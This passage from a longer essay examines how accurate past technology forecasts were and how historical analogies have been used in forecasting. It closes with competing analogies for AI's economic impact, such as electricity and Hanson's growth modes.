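Albright then divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no more than about half were correct in any other field. He attributes the difference to trends that forecasters could already see in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, which let more people experiment with it and so kept the trends going.

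Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that for each innovation someone responsible could argue that success was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Suppose this means that they gave each forecast a 90% chance. With 45% correct, their Brier score is

$$0.45\times(0.9-1)^2+0.55\times(0.9-0)^2=0.45$$

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They may have meant something weaker, for instance that each innovation had a good chance of happening. Muehlhauser considers this reading but thinks the stronger one is right. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave odds for them that ran as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. The hundred on the main list should then have been likelier still.

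### Longer and shorter horizons

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of technology forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

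*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives a success rate of about 38–39% for forecasts looking up to ten years ahead, but only 14% for those looking further ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time frame on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted ten years ahead could therefore come up to three years early or late.

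The same research group later did a larger study for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when making grants. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used forecasts for at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for their rigour and relevance, including UN population projections, NASA studies and *The Year 2000*. One had no original forecasts, and analysts extracted 769 from the other 16. They judged 761 specific enough to check and established what had happened in 435 cases. By the 30% rule, 152 of the 435 (about 35%) succeeded.

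Mullins found no decline over longer horizons. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond 20. That may be partly because the 30% rule allows a wider window for longer forecasts, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a thirty-year one. But Fye et al. used the same rule and did find a decline, so the choice of documents probably matters too. Of the technology forecasts Mullins assessed, 37% succeeded, although all of them had horizons of ten years or more.

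The choice of documents also makes it hard to compare forecasting methods. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts 16%. But half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report, and all 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 document. A better panel of experts might have had a success rate much closer to that of the trend forecasts.

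Kott and Perconti found a far higher score. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in the fields they knew, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. A technology passed if anyone in a developed country was selling it, was using it experimentally or had a working, fully tested prototype, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts too vague to assess. These choices are reasonable for a study of what technology can do, but they mean that the gap between 0.76 and 14% doesn't show that military forecasters are five times better.

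Forecasts about information technology did relatively well across these studies. Albright found that forecasts about computing and communication did best, Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about handling information did better than those about physical effects such as firepower, and Fye et al. found an advantage for computers and robots. The studies used different forecasts and judges, so Albright's 80% is less likely to have been a fluke.

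### Futurists and their judges

Forecasters who extend a steady trend in computing to everything else can still be wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts mainly by assuming that technological progress will keep accelerating. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis gave him a success rate of 86%, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found that 7% were correct.

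Kurzweil's method went wrong in his forecast of life expectancy because he started from a rate that was too high and assumed it would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. The rise at the time was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, according to Luu, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

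Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing people he already knew to be good or bad. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had mostly written things too vague to score. Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, who did much better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. Luu thinks that the good forecasters had deep knowledge of their subjects and learned from their errors, whereas the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. He acknowledges that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. Pool's study has the same weakness, and both studies are more favourable to insiders than Wise's larger sample is.

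Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, assessed dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901). He judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate, according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. Wells expected most people to travel in independent road vehicles, foresaw limited-access motorways, and thought machines would become the main means of waging war. But he expected greater New York to reach 40 million people, about twice its population when Crabtree was writing, and put the future of the aeroplane in a footnote.

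Wells may well have been a better forecaster than Kurzweil, but these scores can't show by how much. Crabtree counted partly correct predictions in the 80%, while Luu was trying to correct a claim he thought was inflated. Neither man seems to have scored the list that the other scored.

### One forecast under different rules

In 1972 somebody predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives this as an example of a forecast precise enough to check. The concentration measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii was about 327 ppm in 1972 and 370 in 2000, and reached 380 in about 2005.

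| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The level must be reached by the stated date | 370 is less than 380 | Fails |
| The date may be wrong by 30% of the time frame | 28 years × 0.3 = 8.4 years, so any date from about 1992 to 2008 counts | Passes |
| Partial credit for the level | 370 / 380 | 97% |
| Partial credit for the predicted rise | (370 − 327) / (380 − 327) | 81% |

All four rules are defensible. A five-year error might not matter to someone planning sea defences, but it would matter to an investor whose loan was due in 2000.

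None of the rules tests whether the forecaster knew anything special. That requires a baseline, a simple prediction that anyone could have made. Between 1960 and 1972 the carbon dioxide concentration rose by about 0.9 ppm a year. Extending that trend for 28 years gives about 352 ppm for 2000, which is 18 ppm too low. The actual forecast was 10 ppm too high, so it fails the strictest rule but is more accurate than the baseline.

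Baselines like this are rarely available for old forecasts. Mullins found that every forecasting method did better than uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, didn't find its model of guessing convincing. A random guess about home satellite broadcasts, for example, is hard to define. When Holden Karnofsky compared science-fiction writers' predictions on his blog, Cold Takes, he found no clear benchmark for a good score and had to judge the difficulty of each prediction himself.

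A rare exception is a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would get about nine right on average, and would do at least as well as the forecasters about 5% of the time. The forecasters probably knew something, but less than the 72% suggests.

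Forecasters can also do well by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's assessment, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Choosing those bets takes judgement, but correctly predicting that something unlikely won't happen is much easier than predicting what will happen instead.

Vague wording causes a different problem, because the judge has to decide what the forecaster meant. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that it could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so Mullins's analysts assumed they must be misreading the forecast. Of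 the forecasts whose outcomes they established, 41% required at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

Even a clear list of hits and misses is hard to interpret if the forecasters didn't say how confident they were. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls an example from Pool in which an analyst gives two outcomes a 30% chance each and a third a 40% chance. The third is the best prediction, but the analyst should expect it to be wrong. A perfectly calibrated analyst who made many such predictions would be right about 40% of the time, a lower success rate than Kahn and Wiener's.

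### Are effects harder to foresee than capabilities?

Wise's comparison is the most direct evidence that they are, because it covers hundreds of predictions from the same country and period. The other samples are mainly capability forecasts. Kott and Perconti, for example, deliberately left out forecasts of how armies would fight in 2020, although they thought some of them looked remarkably good.

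Less systematic evidence supports Wise's finding. In 1968 the Foreign Policy Association, an American educational organisation, published a book of predictions for 2018. When that year arrived, the historian Jill Lepore revisited the book and concluded that most of the predicted machines existed but that most of their consequences were wildly different from those predicted, according to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018). In Crabtree's account, Wells predicted transport and warfare well but never considered that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men. Macaulay's much earlier forecast fits this pattern less neatly, since he was right about living standards and wrong about transport.

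Many forecasts of a technology's effects are less likely to be right than forecasts of the capability alone, because they assume the capability will arrive and then add a claim about what people will do with it. If the capability has a 50% chance of arriving, and the claim about its use has a 60% chance of being right given that it arrives, the whole forecast has a $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, or 30%, chance of being right.

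In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), the sociologist William Ogburn predicted how aircraft would affect 21 areas of life. He expected them to reduce births slightly, because families had put off having children to afford a car and would do the same for an aeroplane. Few families ever bought one, and the American birth rate soon rose sharply. Caslon Analytics quotes the book from a later account by Daniel Bell.

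Forecasts of a technology's effects can be wrong even when the technology arrives on schedule. Both supporters and opponents of the railways expected them to replace horses. But railways carried so much more freight that more horses were needed to take goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses in Britain didn't peak until 1905, as Andrew Odlyzko explains in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. Similarly, a reader in 1967 who knew that Kahn and Wiener would be right about computers might reasonably have expected productivity to grow faster. But according to Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), productivity in the United States and most other developed countries grew less in the 25 years after about 1970 than in the 25 years before.

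Mullins's results help to show which social forecasts are difficult. Only 17 of the 91 economic forecasts succeeded, compared with 47 of the 128 about technology. But demographic forecasts did slightly better than those about technology, at 56 of 135. Population changes slowly, and most of the adults of 2000 had already been born when the forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s were writing. An economy can change direction much faster. (More than half of the economic forecasts also came from scenario exercises, one of the less successful methods, so the subject may not be the only cause.)

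A technology's effects are therefore probably harder to foresee than its capabilities when those effects depend on how people respond to something new. The size of the difference is much less certain, because some of it may come from the difficulty of scoring claims about society. The claim that a machine will change family life is almost too vague to be wrong, and a precise forecast of the birth rate can fail for reasons unrelated to the machine.

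### How many transformations are in the samples?

These studies cover thousands of forecasts but very few large transformations. The period Wise studied includes the spread of electricity, cars and radio in the United States, and Albright's includes the spread of computers. These are general-purpose technologies, but in both periods the economy grew far more slowly than the 20–30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

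A large number of forecasts doesn't make up for a small number of eras. Forecasts from the same period tend to fail together, because a war or a new material can upset many of them at once. If the outcomes of any two forecasts from one era have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts tell a researcher about as much about forecasting in general as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

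Nobody has measured $\rho$ for these collections, but if it were 0.1, Wise's 1,556 predictions would be equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and Albright's 100 to about 9.2. Collecting more predictions from the same fifty years could not have raised Wise's figure above 10. To learn how well forecasters do during a transformation, a researcher would need forecasts from several transformations, but hardly anyone published precise, dated technology forecasts during the industrial revolution.

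The scores also give every forecast the same weight. On Albright's list, the pervasive use of computers in business counts as much as human hibernation. A forecaster who got 99 minor innovations right but missed the one that transformed the economy would score 99%.

Forecasters also lose no points for what they leave out. By Caslon Analytics' count, Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) mentions computers only 12 times, all in passing. A judge can score what Toffler wrote about living on the ocean floor, but the book contains no predictions to score about most of what computers went on to do.

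## How historical analogies are used and tested

Past transformations are so few that forecasters often reason from just one. A *historical analogy* is an inference that a new case will resemble a past one because the two share certain features. Holyoak (2004), in *Analogy*, calls the better-known case the source and the other the target. In Charles Darwin's analogy, the source was farmers breeding only from their best plants, and the target was what happens to plants in the wild.

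### From a past case to a forecast

Suppose a town plans to replace its ferry with a bridge and wants to know how much traffic to expect. A forecaster using an analogy might take four steps.

1. Choose a past case. A nearby town replaced its ferry with a bridge ten years ago.
2. Compare the causes. Traffic there grew because people had been avoiding a slow queue for the ferry, and this town's ferry has a similar queue.
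3. Carry over the outcome. Traffic in the nearby town tripled, so the first estimate is that it will triple here.
4. Adjust for differences. This town already has another bridge five miles away, so fewer people have been staying at home, and traffic will probably less than triple.

The second step, separating the features that matter from those that don't, is the hardest. Two bridges may both be made of steel and painted green, but neither fact has anything to do with their traffic. Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) proposes that people understand an analogy by matching the relations between things and ignoring most of the things' own features. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, for example, students match the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, because in both cases a heavy object at the centre attracts lighter ones. They don't conclude that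 the nucleus is yellow and hot. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, over isolated ones. A forecaster should therefore expect the same outcome in a new case only if the causes it shares with the old case produced that outcome.

An analogy can be a good match and still give a false prediction, as the one between the atom and the solar system does. A planet can orbit the sun for billions of years, but an electron has an electric charge, and according to classical physics a charged object moving in a circle gives off energy, so the electron would fall into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. The analogy fails because of this one difference, and only someone who knew some physics could have told that it mattered more than the others.

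### Which cases come to mind

People can use a past case only if they think of it. In experiments from around 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one student in ten found it unaided. Other students had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Roughly three-quarters of them solved the problem when the experimenters told them the story might help, but only about three in ten did so without the hint.

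According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, most past cases come to mind because their characters or settings are similar to those of the current one, so people often miss earlier cases with the same causes. Gentner's later entry, *Analogy*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that other researchers have disputed how general this is.

Expertise seems to help people draw causal analogies within their own field. Goldwater and colleagues (2021) gave people descriptions of everyday events and asked for analogies. When an event depended on a causal principle that is important in geoscience, expert geoscientists tended to produce analogies based on that principle without being asked. When the principle came from outside their field, they needed a prompt to think about causes, as other people did. This is a problem for anyone forecasting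 a technological transformation, because no one is an expert in all the areas of life it affects.

### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, designed a procedure to make people use analogies more carefully. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes.
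2. Each expert, working alone, lists as many similar past cases as possible.
3. The expert rates how similar each case is to the new one.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes on the list.
5. The administrator works out a forecast from the ratings and outcomes.

The experts don't make the final forecast, so they can't list sensible cases and then follow a hunch instead. But the administrator still has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Suppose an expert on a pay dispute rates three earlier disputes 8, 6 and 5 out of 10 for similarity. The union backed down in the first, and the employer backed down in the other two. An administrator who uses only the most similar case will predict that the union will back down, while one who adds up the ratings for each outcome will predict that the employer will, by 11 points to 8.

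Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies by asking experts to predict what the parties would decide in eight real conflicts, including industrial disputes and an attempted company takeover. Experts who used their judgement alone were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the one they considered closest, 60% of the forecasts were right.

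Direct experience may not have caused the 14-percentage-point difference. Experts were not randomly assigned to have experience, and those who had it had also thought of more cases than some of the others and may have known more about conflicts in general. Even if experience did help, it was of an earlier dispute, not the one they were forecasting, so they had learned something from one case that they could use before living through the next. Hardly anyone has been through two industrial revolutions, though, while there are thousands of past pay disputes that an expert could have been involved in.

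*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* reports a later test of structured analogies on a large technical project. Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and Nikolopoulos gave business students a disguised description of a real European space mission and asked what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. There were five possible answers, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right. Without any method, 22.6% of the students answered correctly. With a simplified version of structured analogies, in which the students made the final forecast themselves, 27.3% did. When students worked in groups and compared their analogies, 57.1% of the groups answered correctly.

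These results are weaker than they look. The first two percentages represent 12 correct students out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so using analogies doesn't seem to have produced any more correct answers. The third represents four groups out of seven. The groups met a week after the students first saw the question and had laptops and internet access. The disguised mission closely resembles Mars Express, which the European Space Agency launched in 2003, so someone could perhaps have looked up the answer. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from working together, according to *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004), an earlier version of their paper.

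The procedure also doesn't stop experts from choosing cases that support what they already believe. Green and Armstrong later used analogies in their own work, comparing global warming with earlier public alarms. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (2013), a reader who taught forecasting and admired Armstrong's methods complained that Green and Armstrong's choice and presentation of cases could be biased. The reader wrote that for Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, they looked only at the ban on the pesticide DDT. A person who thinks an alarm is false can easily remember other false alarms, while someone who thinks it is justified may remember justified ones, such as the alarm over lead in petrol.

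Most published analogies about technology come from one author or a small group who chose the past case themselves, without having to list alternatives or rate how similar the cases were to the new technology. Three of the better-known analogies are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

### The railway and the space programme

In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited *The Railroad and the Space Program*, a collection of essays written with support from NASA. Its purpose was to learn what spaceflight might do to American society by studying what the railways had done to it. The essays covered engineering, business management, the economy and landscape in literature. Mazlish was also interested in whether historical analogy could work as a method, and he drew general rules from the comparison instead of dated forecasts. For example, he expected any invention of this kind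 to help some areas and harm others, and to affect society differently at different stages.

These rules have held up, but almost any large technology would have satisfied them. Spaceflight has not reorganised the economy as people thought the railways had, which was the more specific possibility the comparison suggested. By 1890, sixty years after the first American railways opened, the United States had more than 160,000 miles of track. Sixty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, only about 600 people had been to space. NASA's share of federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Space technology did become commercially important, but mainly through communications and navigation satellites.

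By Gentner's standard, the analogy between railways and space travel was weak in the respects that matter most. Trains and rockets both carry people over long distances and cost governments a lot of money. But the railways changed the economy because they made it cheaper to move goods between places where people already lived and wanted to trade. Rockets to the Moon could not do this, because nobody lived there to trade with. A satellite that relays telephone calls is more like the telegraph, because both made it cheaper to send information.

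The book's best warning came from an estimate by Robert Fogel, an economic historian who contributed an essay. A year earlier, he had calculated what American transport would have cost in 1890 if shippers had relied only on canals, rivers and wagons. He concluded that the railways had added less than 5% to national income by that date. Other historians disputed his method, but if he was even roughly right, the railways, on which the book based its analogy, had a much smaller economic effect than most people believed. Mazlish accepted this and warned against crediting economic growth to a single invention. The more reliable parts of the book therefore owed more to economic history than to comparing trains with rockets.

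### The dynamo and the computer

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that American factories had taken about forty years to benefit much from electricity.

Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large gains came when factory owners put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and shut down one machine without stopping the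 rest. This required new buildings, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked. Electric motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew very quickly for a decade. David attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity growth to the spread of these motors.

He suggested that computers might follow a similar course. The lack of any gain by 1990 didn't show that they were useless, because firms still had to reorganise around them. He gave no date and warned readers not to take the comparison too literally, since information is a very different product from electric current.

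Growth in output per hour in American business, according to official statistics, has been roughly as follows.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3% |
| 2004–2019 | 1.4% |

The gains arrived about five years after David's article. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. In a 2000 study, the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration to information technology. This supports the analogy, although part of the contribution came from the computer industry's own productivity, which had little to do with other firms reorganising their work.

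But the analogy couldn't be used to predict when the gains would arrive, because that depended on when the computer age began. The US Census Bureau received its first commercial computer in 1951, and forty years after that is 1991. Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971, which would move the gains to 2011. The gains actually came between those dates, but a supporter of the analogy could have claimed success if they had come at any point in a span of at least twenty years. Jack Triplett, another economist, objected in 1999 that computer prices had fallen far faster than the price of electricity, so there was little reason to expect the two technologies to spread in the same way. The analogy also gave no indication that the faster growth would end after about a decade.

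The analogy was useful because it gave David a mechanism, the cost and delay of redesigning workplaces, which he had studied in electrification and could look for in computing. An economist in 1990 who only extended the trend of the previous 17 years would have predicted continued slow growth, which would have been right until 1995 but wrong for the next nine years. But David also had detailed statistics on motors, buildings and output, and without them "electricity was slow too" would have been a much weaker argument.

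### The printing press and the internet

James Dewar, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compared the internet with printing in *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998). He saw the press as the first medium that let one person reach many, and networked computers as the first that let many people reach many others. He drew four conclusions from the comparison:

- The changes would be as dramatic as those that followed printing.
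- Unintended consequences would matter more than intended ones.
- The full effects would take decades to appear.
- Governments should leave the internet unregulated and experiment with policy, because societies that restricted printing had suffered for it.

Fewer than one person in twenty used the internet when Dewar was writing, and about two in three do now. Many important consequences were unintended. For example, American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to about $10 billion in 2022, though the engineers who built the network weren't trying to destroy local newspapers' business model. Dewar's second conclusion therefore looks right, but it is difficult to test because nobody has a way to add up all the internet's intended effects and compare them with the unintended ones.

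The first and third conclusions are even harder to check. Dewar drew his comparison with the Reformation and the scientific revolution, which took more than a century, so if someone complains that nothing comparable has happened yet, he can reply that it is too early to tell. The policy advice is easier to test, and it did badly in one important case. The argument from printing suggested that controls would leave a country behind. China censored the internet heavily from the start, yet by the early 2020s it had more than a billion users and some of the world's largest internet companies. Chinese society may have suffered in other ways.

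In 1998 Dewar could also have chosen the telegraph, radio or television as his analogy. These would have suggested large effects on business and entertainment, but probably not another Reformation. He preferred printing because it had introduced a new pattern of communication. The analogy doesn't show whether that pattern caused the upheavals, which is a question about European history. A few people who lived when printing was new had noticed that cheap books might cause religious trouble. The most specific part of Dewar's argument, that ordinary people would now be able to address large audiences, didn't depend on printing, because anyone using an online discussion group in 1998 could already see it happening.

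### The wars and epidemics that officials remembered

These comparisons use cases from long before their writers were born. Officials in a crisis more often compare it to something they have lived through, and two books on American policy describe how this can go wrong.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss the swine flu scare of 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a strain of influenza that seemed related to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. Many senior officials had lived through 1918 as children or heard about it from their parents. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and officials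 halted the campaign in December after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness.

If there was a 10% chance of another 1918, making the vaccine was sensible, even though no pandemic came. The experts' private estimates reportedly ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody seems to have asked for them before the decision. Officials also gave little thought to storing the vaccine and using it only if the disease began to spread. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been much milder, but the vividness of 1918 seems to have made a repeat of it look like the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

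Neustadt and May recommend writing down what is known, unclear and presumed, then listing the likenesses and differences between the new case and the remembered one. They think officials should keep using history. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a comparison with Pearl Harbor made some of President Kennedy's advisers reluctant to launch a surprise air strike, and the delay gave them time to consider a blockade.

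In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examines why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965 in the way it did. President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with several earlier events, especially the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, the Korean War, and France's defeat in Vietnam at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argues that Korea had the most influence. The comparison with Korea suggested that the North was invading the South, that much more than South Vietnam was at stake, and that American troops could succeed. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces approached its border. This risk helps explain why Johnson bombed North Vietnam gradually and rejected plans for a much heavier attack.

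Khong argues that the advisers used history to reach their decisions and not only to persuade others, since they made the same comparisons in private, where they had less need to justify themselves. He also argues that the memory of Korea can explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation over the harsher options, which a general wish to resist communism can't. Other explanations remain possible, since Johnson could have feared war with China without thinking of Korea.

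These books show that remembered events can mislead, but not how often they do. Neustadt and May were teaching officials to avoid mistakes, so they looked for decisions that had gone badly, and Khong chose one of the most disastrous decisions in American foreign policy. Other research also suggests that people rely too heavily on their own past. Malmendier and Nagel, for example, found that people who had lived through poor stock market returns avoided shares for years afterwards. In *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, Armstrong and Green conclude that experience alone has no apparent value when several causes are at work and experts don't get frequent, clear feedback on their predictions. A secretary of state, who may see only two or three wars in a career, gets much less of this feedback than a pilot, who gets it many times a year.

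The debate over Vietnam also shows how hard it would have been to apply Green and Armstrong's finding about direct experience. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, opposed sending troops and thought the French war was a better comparison than Korea. He pointed out that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had been attacked openly, had a fairly stable government and had the support of the United Nations. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s and had heard French officials explain why they were about to win. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who favoured intervention, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when North Korea invaded. Each man had direct experience of the case he thought was closest, so Johnson could not use their experience to choose between them.

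## What past transformations are taken to show about AI

In 1965 Ball and Rusk could each point to a past war that supported his advice, and people who disagree about AI can similarly point to different past transformations that support their views. Some compare AI with electricity, others with the invention of farming or the atomic bomb. Their forecasts range from decades of gradual adjustment to an economy that doubles in size within weeks.

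### Electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy slowly. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument is roughly this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.
2. Such a technology changes an economy only after developers have built useful products with it and organisations have changed how they work.
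3. Those changes happen at the speed of people and institutions, and better AI does little to speed them up.
4. So the large effects will take decades, even if AI's capabilities improve quickly.

The first premise is fairly safe. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) explains the term by contrasting steam power with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan supported the second premise with the slow electrification of factories, an example David had earlier applied to computers. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts that delay at about fifty years.

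The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But the first example also counts against them, because by their own account the use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. What had looked like human habit was a barrier that a software update could remove.

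Narayanan and Kapoor also try to explain why AI seems to be spreading so fast. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers and internet access to become cheap, and by then many had tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so people keep having to decide whether to use them, even if most decide against it. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the impression of speed as a bias, then concluded that it had a real cause. If they are right, living through the spread of AI gives people a misleading impression of its pace.

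Slow effects can still be enormous. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk by proponents and critics of the normal-technology view, says that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution led machines to take over most physical ones. That might well meet the verbal definition of transformative AI, so the normal-technology forecast is mainly about speed. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't show that the forecast is wrong.

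A better objection is that factory owners had to redesign their buildings themselves because a motor couldn't. An AI that could do everything an engineer or a manager does might itself redesign the workplace, or run a new firm that never had the old layout.

### Farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used estimates of world output over two million years, most of them based on guesses about population. He found that output grew at a fairly steady rate for a very long time, then switched to a much faster steady rate, and later switched again. He calls each period a *growth mode*. The rounded figures below come from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, except for the speed-ups, which are calculated from the doubling times.

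| Mode | Output doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 278 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson's argument is that if the economy switches modes again, and the new switch resembles the old ones, growth will become astonishingly fast. With a speed-up of $k$, the next doubling time is

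$$D_{\text{next}}=\frac{D_{\text{now}}}{k}$$

The geometric mean of 278 and 60 is about 129, and 15 years divided by 129 is about 42 days. An economy that doubled that often would grow nearly 400-fold in a year. Without the switch to farming, $k$ is 60 and the answer is three months. Without the switch to industry, $k$ is 278 and the answer is 20 days. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which doesn't follow from a 15-year doubling time. It fits better with the doubling time of about six years that his earlier paper estimated for a fully industrial economy.)

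Dropping either transition therefore changes the answer by a factor of about two. Deciding what counts as a transition changes it far more. In the earlier paper, Hanson fitted two equations to the same data. One adds four exponential curves together. The other combines three of them, using

$$C(x,y)=\left(x^a+y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the output of the old and new modes, and a low value of $a$ makes the switch between them gradual. The two equations have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

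But the first equation splits the industrial revolution into two steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and the second step was only about a fourfold speed-up. If the next transition is like that, output will double every four years, growing 19% a year. The second equation, which Hanson prefers, treats industry as a single mode and gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The longest of these predicted doubling times is about 160 times the shortest, and the data barely favour one equation over the other.

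The method can be tested once, on the industrial revolution. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 knew the growth figures for hunting and farming. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming, 278 times as fast as under hunting. If the next mode brought the same speedup, output would double every $900/278\approx3.2$ years, or grow by 24% a year. The industrial economy actually came to double about every 15 years, which is 4.7% a year. The forecaster would also have expected farming to last for nine doublings, as hunting had, and so would have predicted the industrial revolution about 1,800 years too late. But the forecaster would have taken seriously the possibility that growth could speed up enormously, which Smith, Malthus and Ricardo ruled out.

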